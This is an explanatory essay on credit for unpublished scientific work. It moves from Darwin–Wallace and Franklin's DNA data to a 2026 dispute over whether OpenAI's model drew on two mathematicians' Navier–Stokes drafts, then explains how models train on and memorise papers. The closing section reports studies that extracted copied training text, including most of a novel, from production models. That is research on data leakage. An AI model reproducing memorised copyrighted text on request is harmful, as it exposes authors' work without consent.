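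Lyell and Hooker acted within the week. The Linnean Society of London was holding an extra meeting on 1 July to fill a council seat left vacant by a former president's death. There they presented an extract from Darwin's 1844 essay, part of his letter to Gray, and then Wallace's essay. In their covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, they wrote that both authors had "unreservedly placed their papers in our hands". That was not true of Wallace, who had asked only that Lyell see the essay and knew nothing of the meeting.

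Lyell and Hooker mentioned in the same letter that Darwin had proposed to get Wallace's consent. Judging by how long the men's letters took, asking Wallace and getting his reply would have taken about five months. The delay would have harmed science little, but Darwin would have lost his claim to be among the first to publish if Wallace had meanwhile sent a copy elsewhere.

Darwin and Wallace were not treated equally. According to Beccaloni (2015), in *Alfred Russel Wallace and Natural Selection*, Hooker sent Darwin the proofs and invited him to make any changes he liked, and Darwin made many. Wallace saw no proofs and later wrote corrections into his own copy. Lyell and Hooker ordered the papers by date, which put Darwin first. They relied on a note of Darwin's to date his earliest sketch to 1839. The editors of his correspondence have found no sketch from before 1842, but that date would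 also have put him first.

Historians disagree about whether the arrangement was wrong. Beccaloni argues that publishing someone's work without their agreement was as unacceptable then as it is now. Van Wyhe (2020) argues in *A.R. Wallace in the light of historical method* that the conventions of the time let the recipient publish such an essay unless its author had marked it private, and that the complaint about consent dates only from a 1968 article by Barbara Beddall. He is right that earlier writers mostly admired the arrangement. Darwin's brother Erasmus called it one of the few bright points in the history of rival claims. But if nobody had thought Wallace's permission mattered, Darwin would hardly have proposed asking for it.

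Wallace did not object. In an October letter, *From Alfred Russel Wallace to J. D. Hooker*, he thanked Hooker and called the course Darwin's friends had taken "strictly just to both parties". He said he would have been sorry to see his essay in print without Darwin's earlier and fuller work, and he thought himself lucky, since the first discoverer usually got all the merit. Eleven years later he mentioned that the essay had been "printed without my knowledge". His approval makes the outcome look fair, but Darwin's friends could not have known in June that he would give it.

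Some writers have made a worse accusation, that Darwin received the essay earlier than he admitted and borrowed from it. In 1972 H. Lewis McKinney found that another of Wallace's letters had reached England two weeks before the date Darwin gave for the essay, and assumed that Wallace had posted the two together. Van Wyhe answers that Wallace was replying to a letter from Darwin that arrived on the March steamer, so the essay must have left in April. Mail sent then reached London on 17 June, the day before Darwin wrote to Lyell. In any case, Hooker had read Darwin's main argument in 1847.

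Van Wyhe also points out that the Victorians recognised at least three kinds of priority, for having an idea first, telling colleagues first and publishing first. Darwin already had the first two, and the joint paper gave him and Wallace equal shares in the third. Newton and Leibniz had fought as if there were only one kind, so neither could give way without losing all the credit.

### Franklin and DNA, 1953

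James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. They built models to fit the rules of chemistry and other people's measurements, and took no X-ray photographs themselves. The best measurements came from Rosalind Franklin, a chemist at King's College London, whose colleague Maurice Wilkins was also studying DNA. Franklin and Wilkins got on badly, and most of their results were unpublished.

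*Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix* (Elkin, 2003) describes two ways that some of Franklin's results reached Cambridge. First, without asking Franklin, Wilkins showed Watson the X-ray image now known as Photograph 51, which she and her student Raymond Gosling had made in May 1952. Then Max Perutz, Crick's supervisor, gave Crick a report that the King's group had written for its funder, the Medical Research Council. In it, Franklin gave distances between DNA's phosphate groups, placed those groups on the outside of the molecule, and described the crystal's symmetry. Crick recognised the symmetry from his thesis work on haemoglobin and deduced that DNA's two chains run in opposite directions.

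The report was not confidential. But John Randall, who ran the King's laboratory, was furious that Perutz had shown it to competitors, according to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco.

*A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (Watson and Crick, 1953) announced the discovery of DNA's structure. Articles from King's College London followed it in the same issue of *Nature*, and Watson and Crick wrote that they had been "not aware of the details" of the results in them. In their closing thanks, they said they had been "stimulated by a knowledge of the general nature" of unpublished work by Wilkins, Franklin and their colleagues. They may not have known every detail, but Crick had read exact figures, which "general nature" describes poorly. They also wrote that the structure remained unproved until someone had checked it against more exact data than had been published, though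 they had already checked it against some such data.

Watson and Crick were more open about Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, their rivals in California, who had "kindly made their manuscript available to us in advance of publication". This was easy to acknowledge, since Watson and Crick went on to explain why their rivals' structure was wrong.

The Exploratorium reports that an earlier draft of Watson and Crick's paper praised the "very beautiful" experiments at King's and mentioned that much of the material there was unpublished. Wilkins advised them to cut both remarks, and they did. The cuts made the published paper vaguer about the work at King's, but also fairer to Franklin, because the sentence of praise had named Wilkins and not her.

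Watson made the story famous in his memoir *The Double Helix* (1968), where he presented himself as having obtained Franklin's data behind her back. In 2023 Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort, who were writing biographies of Crick and Watson, argued in *Nature* that this version is misleading. They called Franklin "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix", according to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023).

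Cobb and Comfort explained their evidence in Science News' *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role in the discovery*. In 1953 a journalist, Joan Bruce, drafted an article for *Time* that presented the Cambridge and London pairs as collaborators, and asked Franklin to check it. That January, Pauline Cowan, a student at King's, wrote to Crick that Franklin and Gosling were about to give a seminar, but that he might not want to come because it would not go into much detail and Perutz already knew the results. Two months after the papers came out, Franklin presented the structure at a Royal Society exhibition under everyone's names. She never complained, and she later became a close friend of Crick and his wife.

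These documents make it hard to believe that the Cambridge pair hid everything from Franklin. Cobb also found in her notes that she knew the form of DNA in Photograph 51 was some kind of helix, and had chosen to study the other, more crystalline form because it gave sharper images. The evidence that she consented to the use of her data is weaker. Cowan's remark suggests that people at King's knew Perutz had the figures, but it isn't permission for Crick to build a rival model with them, and the exhibition and the friendship both came after publication. AP's *Rosalind Franklin’s role in DNA discovery gets a new twist* (2023) reports that the two historians themselves accept that Watson and Crick relied on research from Franklin's laboratory without permission.

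Scholars also disagree about how much the data mattered. Elkin thinks Watson and Crick could not have proposed the structure so early in 1953 without the data, and notes that Crick several times called the report essential. In 2023 Cobb agreed that the pair could not have succeeded without the data from King's, which he said they used to check their models. Cobb (2025) goes further in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data*, writing that the breakthrough itself involved none of Franklin's data, since the pair spent a month fitting cardboard shapes together and only afterwards saw that the result matched.

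Both accounts may be partly right, because the cardboard shapes represented the bases, which form the rungs of the ladder, while the report mainly helped with the rails. But using measurements to rule out wrong models still counts as using them. In a document held by the National Library of Medicine, Crick speculated about what might have happened "if Rosalind Franklin had let us see the details" of her X-ray work, which suggests he did not think she had shared them.

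Franklin had drafted her own paper on the helix by 17 March 1953, the day before Wilkins wrote that he had received the Cambridge manuscript. Her article came third in *Nature*, after those by Watson and Crick and by Wilkins's group. Elkin argues that this position made it look like mere support for a model that her work had helped produce. Watson, Crick and Wilkins shared a Nobel Prize in 1962, four years after Franklin's death made her ineligible.

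### Genomes released overnight

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, could not work if each laboratory withheld its results. But successful researchers customarily kept data private for as long as possible, as the project scientist David Haussler recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, reports that in 1991 it and the Department of Energy began to require data release within six months. Five years later the project's leaders met in Bermuda and cut the period to a day.

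Under the *Bermuda Principles*, laboratories were to put every assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 to 2,000 DNA letters into a public database within 24 hours, according to Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*. They were to release finished sequence just as quickly. The main advocates were the biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had shared data daily with other researchers studying a nematode worm. The participants reaffirmed the principles in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, and NHGRI then made daily release its policy for large sequencing centres.

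Because the data were public immediately, an outsider could download a nearly complete genome and publish the first account of it while the sequencing team was still correcting errors. Scientists, funders and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to address this problem. They agreed that producers would keep releasing data at once and would publish an early description of each project that others could cite. In return, users would cite the source and let the producers publish the first analysis of the whole data set. Anyone could still study a single gene without waiting.

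The agreement covered "community resource projects", which are set up to produce data for everyone. The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda* describes a proposal to apply rapid release more widely, perhaps even to a microbe sequenced by one small laboratory. Such a laboratory would risk more than a large centre, whose funding depends on producing data rather than on being the first to interpret them.

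The Fort Lauderdale agreement was a matter of etiquette, enforced mainly by editors and funders. Some databases have since set formal embargoes, during which users may study the data but not publish on them. In 2009 a group at Yale had to retract a paper on the genetics of addiction from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* because it came out before the embargo on the data ended.

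### Viruses shared on conditions

Virus data raise the same problem with higher stakes. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, was designed to win back countries with such objections. Its users must identify themselves and agree to credit both the laboratory that collected a sample and the one that sequenced it. They must also do their best to collaborate with the collecting laboratory, and may not pass the data on. Laboratories around the world deposited millions of coronavirus genomes on these terms during the COVID-19 pandemic.

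Many scientists found the terms too restrictive. In early 2021 hundreds of them signed a letter asking laboratories to put coronavirus genomes in databases without such conditions, so that anyone could combine and republish them.

The collaboration clause proved hard to apply in a 2023 dispute. Chinese scientists had briefly posted genetic data from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 cases occurred. Researchers in other countries downloaded the files, found raccoon dog DNA in samples that had tested positive for the virus, and published a report before the Chinese team's own paper appeared. GISAID suspended their accounts for breaking the terms. The researchers replied that they had contacted the Chinese team and offered to collaborate, which the terms seem to require. They also thought that evidence about the origin of a three-year-old pandemic should not wait any longer.

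### Polymath, 2009

Data producers give up secrecy but still want to publish the first paper. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether mathematicians could give up both by solving a hard problem together in public. He proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be pictured as noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. The theorem implies that if the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares, however small, must have completed a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991, but their indirect proof did not show how many dimensions were enough.

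Participants were to post each idea as soon as they had it, even if it was half-formed, and not work on it alone for long. Within about six weeks, 27 people had written some 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2012 under the name D. H. J. Polymath, with "D. H. J." taken from the initials of the theorem.

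The group's byline names no participant, but its discussion is still online, with a name and a time on every comment, so a reader can find out who suggested which step. Hardly any hiring committee will read 800 comments, though, and citation indexes treat Polymath as one person. That mattered little to Gowers or to Terence Tao, another leading participant, because both already had a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A doctoral student who contributed the crucial lemma would have given up much more. Under the earlier model of sharing, people keep partial results to themselves when those results earn no credit, so it is not surprising that few problems have been solved this way.

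A later project showed how individual credit could survive alongside shared credit. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other, and a Polymath group led by Tao reduced the distance to 4,680. James Maynard, a postdoctoral researcher working alone, reduced it to 600 by a different method. Tao had found much the same method at about the same time but did not publish a competing paper, so Maynard's result appeared under his name alone. It would have appeared under Polymath's name if he had developed the method in the project's comments. Maynard then joined the Polymath group, which reduced the distance to 246.

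### The rule on unpublished work

Scientists on every side of these disputes treated published results as free to use with credit. Watson and Crick relied on published measurements of the proportions of the four bases in DNA and cited Erwin Chargaff and G. R. Wyatt for them. Nobody has suggested that they should have asked permission.

Using unpublished work requires the consent of the people who did it, and consent to one use does not cover another. Wallace agreed that Lyell could read his essay, and the King's group agreed that its funder's committee could read its report, but neither had agreed to the uses that followed. The rule is stricter than for published work because other people's use can only strengthen a dated public claim, whereas anyone who uses an unpublished result first may collect the whole reward.

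In both cases, someone other than the main beneficiary went beyond what the researcher had consented to. Lyell and Hooker put Wallace's essay before the Society, and Wilkins and Perutz passed on Franklin's results, so Darwin, Watson and Crick could each say they had taken nothing. The rule therefore has to bind both the person who hands over the work and the person who uses it. Thanking the researcher does not replace consent, though leaving out the thanks makes matters worse.

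Owners can also consent in advance to everyone using their data, as the genome laboratories did, or attach conditions, as GISAID's depositors do, so that the data are public but some uses are restricted.

When two groups reach a result at nearly the same time, the usual advice is to publish both papers together. Nobody then has to decide who was first by a few days or weeks, and each group's work helps to confirm the other's. This works best when both groups agree to it, but the order of the papers still matters. Darwin was printed before Wallace, and Watson and Crick before Franklin, and readers took those printed first to be the discoverers, although Wallace and Franklin had each supplied something that the others had used or responded to.

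Nobody knows how often researchers break the rule on unpublished work. Merton's figure of 33 per cent counts disputes, some of them unfounded, and leaves out victims who never found out. Breaches are also hard to prove because multiple discovery is common. A rival who has seen a draft can always say that he would have reached the result anyway, and he may be right. The question came up again in 2026, in a dispute over unpublished drafts about the equations of fluid flow. The best protection for a researcher who receives a rival's unpublished work is to say what arrived and when, and to show dated evidence of what was already on paper. Darwin thought of this in June 1858, when he offered to send Wallace a copy of his letter to Gray.

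## The Navier–Stokes dispute over unpublished drafts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law to each small part of a fluid, which speeds up or slows down because of pressure, viscosity (friction with the surrounding fluid) and outside forces such as gravity. For about ninety years mathematicians could not say whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a *blow-up*). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

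Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem, which lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. In statements A and B, smooth flows always stay smooth. In statements C and D, a flow can blow up even though the outside force on it is smooth, meaning the force can be differentiated any number of times. In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D. Two mathematicians who used its products had been taking the same route but had not yet published anything.

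Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened that route. They worked without the computer simulations that most specialists used to look for a blow-up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combine infinitely many layers of flow. Each layer behaves well and needs only a smooth outside force, but together the layers blow up.

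The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, in the sum ½ sin 4*x* + ¼ sin 16*x* + ⅛ sin 64*x* + …, each wave is half as high as the last and oscillates four times as fast. The total stays finite, but the waves' steepest slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total has no definite slope anywhere. It would be smooth if the heights shrank much faster.

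By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blow-up under a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Córdoba and two co-authors (2025) did the same for the Boussinesq equations, in which differences in density drive the flow. Their force had a first derivative but not, in general, a second. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

### From 15 August to 8 September 2026

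Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year on this with help from language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for both the Boussinesq and the Euler equations. They verified it in Lean on 22 August and started turning the machine's proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read, into a version people could follow.

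According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups of agents (copies of the model that can use tools) tried statements A and B or C and D. The agents also tried easier problems, and after about 50 hours nearly 100 agents had produced a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. This is a stronger result than Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which used an outside force.

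OpenAI then moved its agents onto Navier–Stokes. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that the rumour was probably about him, that he and Alpöge were working together privately and not for their employers, and that they would post their work shortly. In the reply, as he quotes it, the mathematician asked for any details that would help the two sides avoid competing. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, OpenAI switched to Navier–Stokes on 3 or 4 September, around the time of this exchange. OpenAI attributes the switch to the success on Euler, and the timing doesn't show otherwise, but its published account omits the exchange.

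The two sides spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's three papers just before midnight on the 7th, with a statement about the calls and an apology that one of the papers was "AI slop". OpenAI published its proof about twelve hours later.

### What happened on the calls

Buckmaster spoke with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, and one of Bubeck's colleagues. Alpöge did not take part. Bubeck answered Buckmaster's statement on 8 September, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his reply.

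| Point | Buckmaster | Bubeck | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human help with OpenAI's proof | Bubeck claimed there was very little, but a whole team had worked on it | The team had no research-level expertise in fluids and could not contribute to the mathematics | Bubeck's text message; OpenAI's own account of how staff directed the agents |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | He never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, but said things would be simpler if he didn't work for Anthropic | Each man's word, though both agree that the employer was an obstacle |
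| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat | A very poor choice of words, which he took back at once, after Buckmaster threatened to go to the press | Both agree that he said it |
| Anthropic's role | None; the work was a private collaboration | The pair admitted using internal Anthropic models | Each man's word |

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another, so the proof did not come from a single prompt. But that work doesn't require knowing much about fluids, so Bubeck may be right that the mathematics came from the model.

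The authorship dispute may depend on which paper the men meant. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered, among other things, to have him alone write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Both accounts would be true if Bubeck wanted Alpöge kept off only the paper on OpenAI's proof. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the offer to make Buckmaster lead author.

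The best evidence of OpenAI's initial intentions is Bubeck's first text to Alpöge, and Bubeck has confirmed that a screenshot of it is genuine. He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and wrote that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. He believed then that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and he says he learned otherwise only on the call.

### Could the drafts have reached the model?

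Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked on the call whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model had not looked up user data, but he got no answer about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

People at OpenAI could have read the drafts, or the agents could have looked them up while working. OpenAI denies both. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live web access. The drafts could also have been in the model's training data. On 8 September the company wrote that this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

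A day later OpenAI was much firmer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company's statement to *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, through training or otherwise. That period includes the 15 August breakthrough. But the statement covers only Buckmaster, not Alpöge, who sent him the first machine-written proof, and it leaves out the earlier part of the year's work. The two statements are therefore compatible, and the later one leaves part of the question open.

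De-identification doesn't help much here. Removing a patient's name from a medical record protects the patient, but removing an author's name from a proof leaves the proof intact and takes away the information needed to give credit.

Neither side can settle the dispute without the other's records. Buckmaster and Alpöge know which accounts and settings they used, but they cannot see what went into the model. OpenAI can check, but others have to take its word for what it finds, and the methods for estimating which training texts influenced an output require access to the model and its training data. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the Lean check establishes that a proof is correct but doesn't show where the ideas came from.

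Comparing the proofs does little to settle the dispute. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method from the pair's. Its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster took the word "forced" as a red flag, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. But the similarity has an innocent explanation. Statements C and D are in the official problem, OpenAI says it tried all four statements, and its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

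Stronger evidence would be an odd or needlessly complicated step that appears in both proofs but in no published paper, much as a repeated misprint shows that somebody copied a reference. Finding no such step would not clear OpenAI, because a model could have learned a general strategy without any of its details.

Notebookcheck reports that Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, also questioned OpenAI. He wrote to the company in August after it announced the first known example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object whose existence had been an open question. Thom and a colleague had worked on related problems in ChatGPT for months, and he asked whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them. He received a one-line reply saying that this had not happened, and he thinks it answered only the question about access.

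### What counts as use and as consent

OpenAI would have needed the pair's consent to use their drafts, just as Watson and Crick needed Franklin's to use her measurements. If someone at OpenAI had read the drafts, or the agents had retrieved them, that would clearly be use. Training on them would also be use if it made the model better at this problem, even if nobody had read them. In that case OpenAI would be less to blame than if it had sought out the drafts, but it would still owe the pair credit.

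No scientific norm forbids working on a problem because others may have solved it. OpenAI admits that the rumour started its effort, but says the rumour was inaccurate and did not include a method. Even so, news that a problem has a solution is valuable, because a rival can then spend heavily on it with less risk. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw is now enough for people to set AI agents to find it.

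OpenAI's position is awkward because the pair were also its customers. A referee who receives a rival's manuscript is not supposed to race its author to the result, because the author sent it for another purpose. Someone who pastes a draft into Codex likewise sends it only to get help with it. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asks what happens when a company that sells research tools can also spend far more than its customers on the same problem. Bubeck put the cost of OpenAI's effort at several million dollars.

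OpenAI might answer that its users agree to training. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms let it train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but exclude business accounts by default. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that opting out does not remove earlier ChatGPT conversations that were already eligible. Nobody has said publicly which kind of account Buckmaster and Alpöge had.

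The terms are public, and a mathematician with a valuable secret could be expected to read them. But leaving a default setting unchanged is weak consent. It means at most agreeing that OpenAI may use the text to improve its models, and few would take that to include helping the company prove the same theorem first. Drafts also often have several authors, and one who pastes a draft into a personal account can't consent for co-authors who have never seen that account's settings.

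### What a fair joint release would have been

Buckmaster says he declined two offers from OpenAI. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, he would write up OpenAI's proof under his own name.

The offer to publish a day apart was close to the usual advice for rivals who finish at the same time. Each side would have received credit for what it had proved. But the pair would have had to publish immediately, and Buckmaster wanted weeks to make the proofs readable, though he ended up publishing in a hurry.

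The other offer was generous to Buckmaster but would have misplaced the credit, because he had not found that proof. Rewriting and explaining it might have earned him authorship, much as it did for Alman and Vassilevska Williams with 3SUM, but then Alpöge should have had the same opportunity on the same terms. OpenAI had an understandable commercial reason to deny a competitor's employee access to its unreleased model, but that reason has no bearing on who deserves credit.

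A fairer plan would have been to give the pair a few weeks and then release everything on the same day. The pair would have had priority for Euler with a smooth force, which OpenAI concedes, and OpenAI would have had priority for Navier–Stokes and for Euler without a force. A mathematician both sides trusted could have examined OpenAI's dated prompts and logs beforehand. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, so this would not have been a large step.

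Both sides had computer-checked proofs and could have left dated copies with someone neutral, as Boyle did with the Royal Society. The copies would have been evidence of priority even if a rumour had started a race and a third group had published first during a delay of a few weeks.

A fair announcement would also have named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa near the top. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, and Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's 166-page paper discusses their work, but the company's public announcement names Buckmaster and Alpöge but not them. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

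### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint declaration, which Terence Tao posted on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The medalists argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve them mainly to gain understanding. By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed. Tao's signature drew attention because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

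The medallists discuss credit in two sentences of the declaration. They write that people often announce AI solutions in a rush, without time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They don't mention Navier–Stokes, or what companies may do with drafts that users type into their tools. Slower announcements would help with missing references, but Buckmaster still would not know what the model had trained on.

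Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him. His main objection is that many mathematicians, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. The disagreement affects credit, because whoever solves a problem first has done the main thing if solving it is the goal, but if the goal is understanding, people who explain a machine's proof may deserve as much recognition as its discoverer. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for new and compelling explanations.

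Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI will upset a system that gives prizes to the first person to solve a hard problem. He compares this change to GPS replacing the skill of finding longitude, which nobody misses. But the comparison leaves out the people whose work the AI built on, who in this case were still working on the problem.

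M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thinks the medallists missed a chance to reform how mathematicians reward each other, since universities have long counted papers. Calegari (2026) similarly writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and training students than over trillion-dollar companies. He does, however, think OpenAI's papers violate the community's expectations about attribution.

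Doğan also says mathematicians' norms do not govern the companies. OpenAI's behaviour only partly supports this claim. It offered to recognise the pair's priority, conceded the forced Euler result to them and said it would not claim the prize, none of which the law required. It may have been protecting its reputation, but people often follow norms for that reason.

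## How a model uses papers in training, and what can be traced back

Buckmaster and Alpöge could not find out whether their drafts had reached OpenAI's model. Published papers are easier to trace, at least into models whose developers release their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, releases the data for its Olmo models.

Suppose four chemists published an open-access article in 2019 about a catalyst they named KX-4, and reported that it works best at 214 °C. (The chemists and the catalyst are fictional.)

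### From article to parameters

Ai2 could have picked up the article for peS2o, a set of open-access papers that it prepared for training. The second version has about 39 million documents and 42 billion words (Soldaini and Lo, 2023, *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*). About 8.2 million of the documents are full papers, and the rest are titles with abstracts. To be included in full, a paper had to be in English, have at least 500 words and be published after 1969, which rules out Watson and Crick's 1953 article. The software kept each paper's headings and paragraphs but removed its figures, tables and references, so the list in which the chemists credited earlier work would have been removed before training began. Each record has an identifier that anyone can use to look up the authors, but training uses only the text.

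Ai2 has since built a much larger set. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its crawler collected 238 million PDFs, focusing on academic sites and paper repositories. It followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls, though that alone does not make the collection lawful. Filters for language, spam, duplicates, private information and poor quality cut the total to 108 million, and 83.8 million documents contributed to the final corpus. The privacy filter makes an exception for authors' names and employers, because authors publish research for anyone to read. This time the model would probably see the chemists' names above their text.

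Web pages, which supply most of the corpus, were filtered more strictly. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced them from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The software kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. That rule is sensible for training, but it doesn't take into account which page was published first, so if another website reposted the chemists' abstract, the repost may be the copy that survived.

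The software next splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a name like KX-4 takes several. The model receives the tokens in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it reaches "KX-4 works best at" and gives the true continuation, 214, a probability of 2 per cent. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 3.9 here and would be 0.7 at 50 per cent. For each parameter, the software calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. The software averages the gradients of many documents and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The updated parameters contain no record of which document caused which part of the shift.

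Training on a passage that the model already predicts well changes the model very little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true token. Other things being equal, the gradient from a token predicted at 99 per cent is a fiftieth the size of the gradient from a token predicted at 50 per cent. If several papers report the same temperature, most of the effect will come from those used in training while the model still gave that value a low probability. Developers shuffle the documents, so the order in which the model is trained on these papers is unrelated to the order in which they were published.

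### One part in a billion

The final Olmo 3 corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs supply 805 billion, or 13.6 per cent, at an average of about 9,600 tokens per paper. Papers from arXiv, with their mathematical notation intact, add nearly 1 per cent. Ai2 deliberately repeats some sources. The arXiv papers contain 21 billion tokens but take up 51 billion in the corpus, so the model trained on each passage more than twice on average.

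Other developers use more text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that an open model trained on 8 trillion tokens and then on another 3.2 trillion. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a paper of 10,000 tokens is one part in a billion. But all the papers together make up about a seventh of what Olmo 3 trained on.

A paper's share of the training text is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a particular answer. The chemists' article may be the only document that helps when someone asks about KX-4, but it contributes almost nothing when someone asks for a polite email.

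### What stays in the model

A trained model is too small to store its whole training corpus. The Olmo 3 corpus takes up 23.7 terabytes at four bytes a token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 1/370 of the corpus's size.

Models reproduce some of their training text word for word. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with their full training data and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied exactly from that data.

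| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a new document similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the copied text was licences, computer code and templates. After a sentence of academic prose, the models often printed an open-access licence notice, the kind that tells readers to credit the authors.

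The models reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document they had been given in only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of attempts, mostly when the corpus contained duplicates of that document.

Famous books are an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the researchers obtained 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any safeguards. Most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books, with models from four companies, yielded 10 per cent or less. The chemists' article exists in only a few copies, so the model has probably not stored it word for word. It is more likely to have stored the abstract of a famous paper, which appears on hundreds of web pages.

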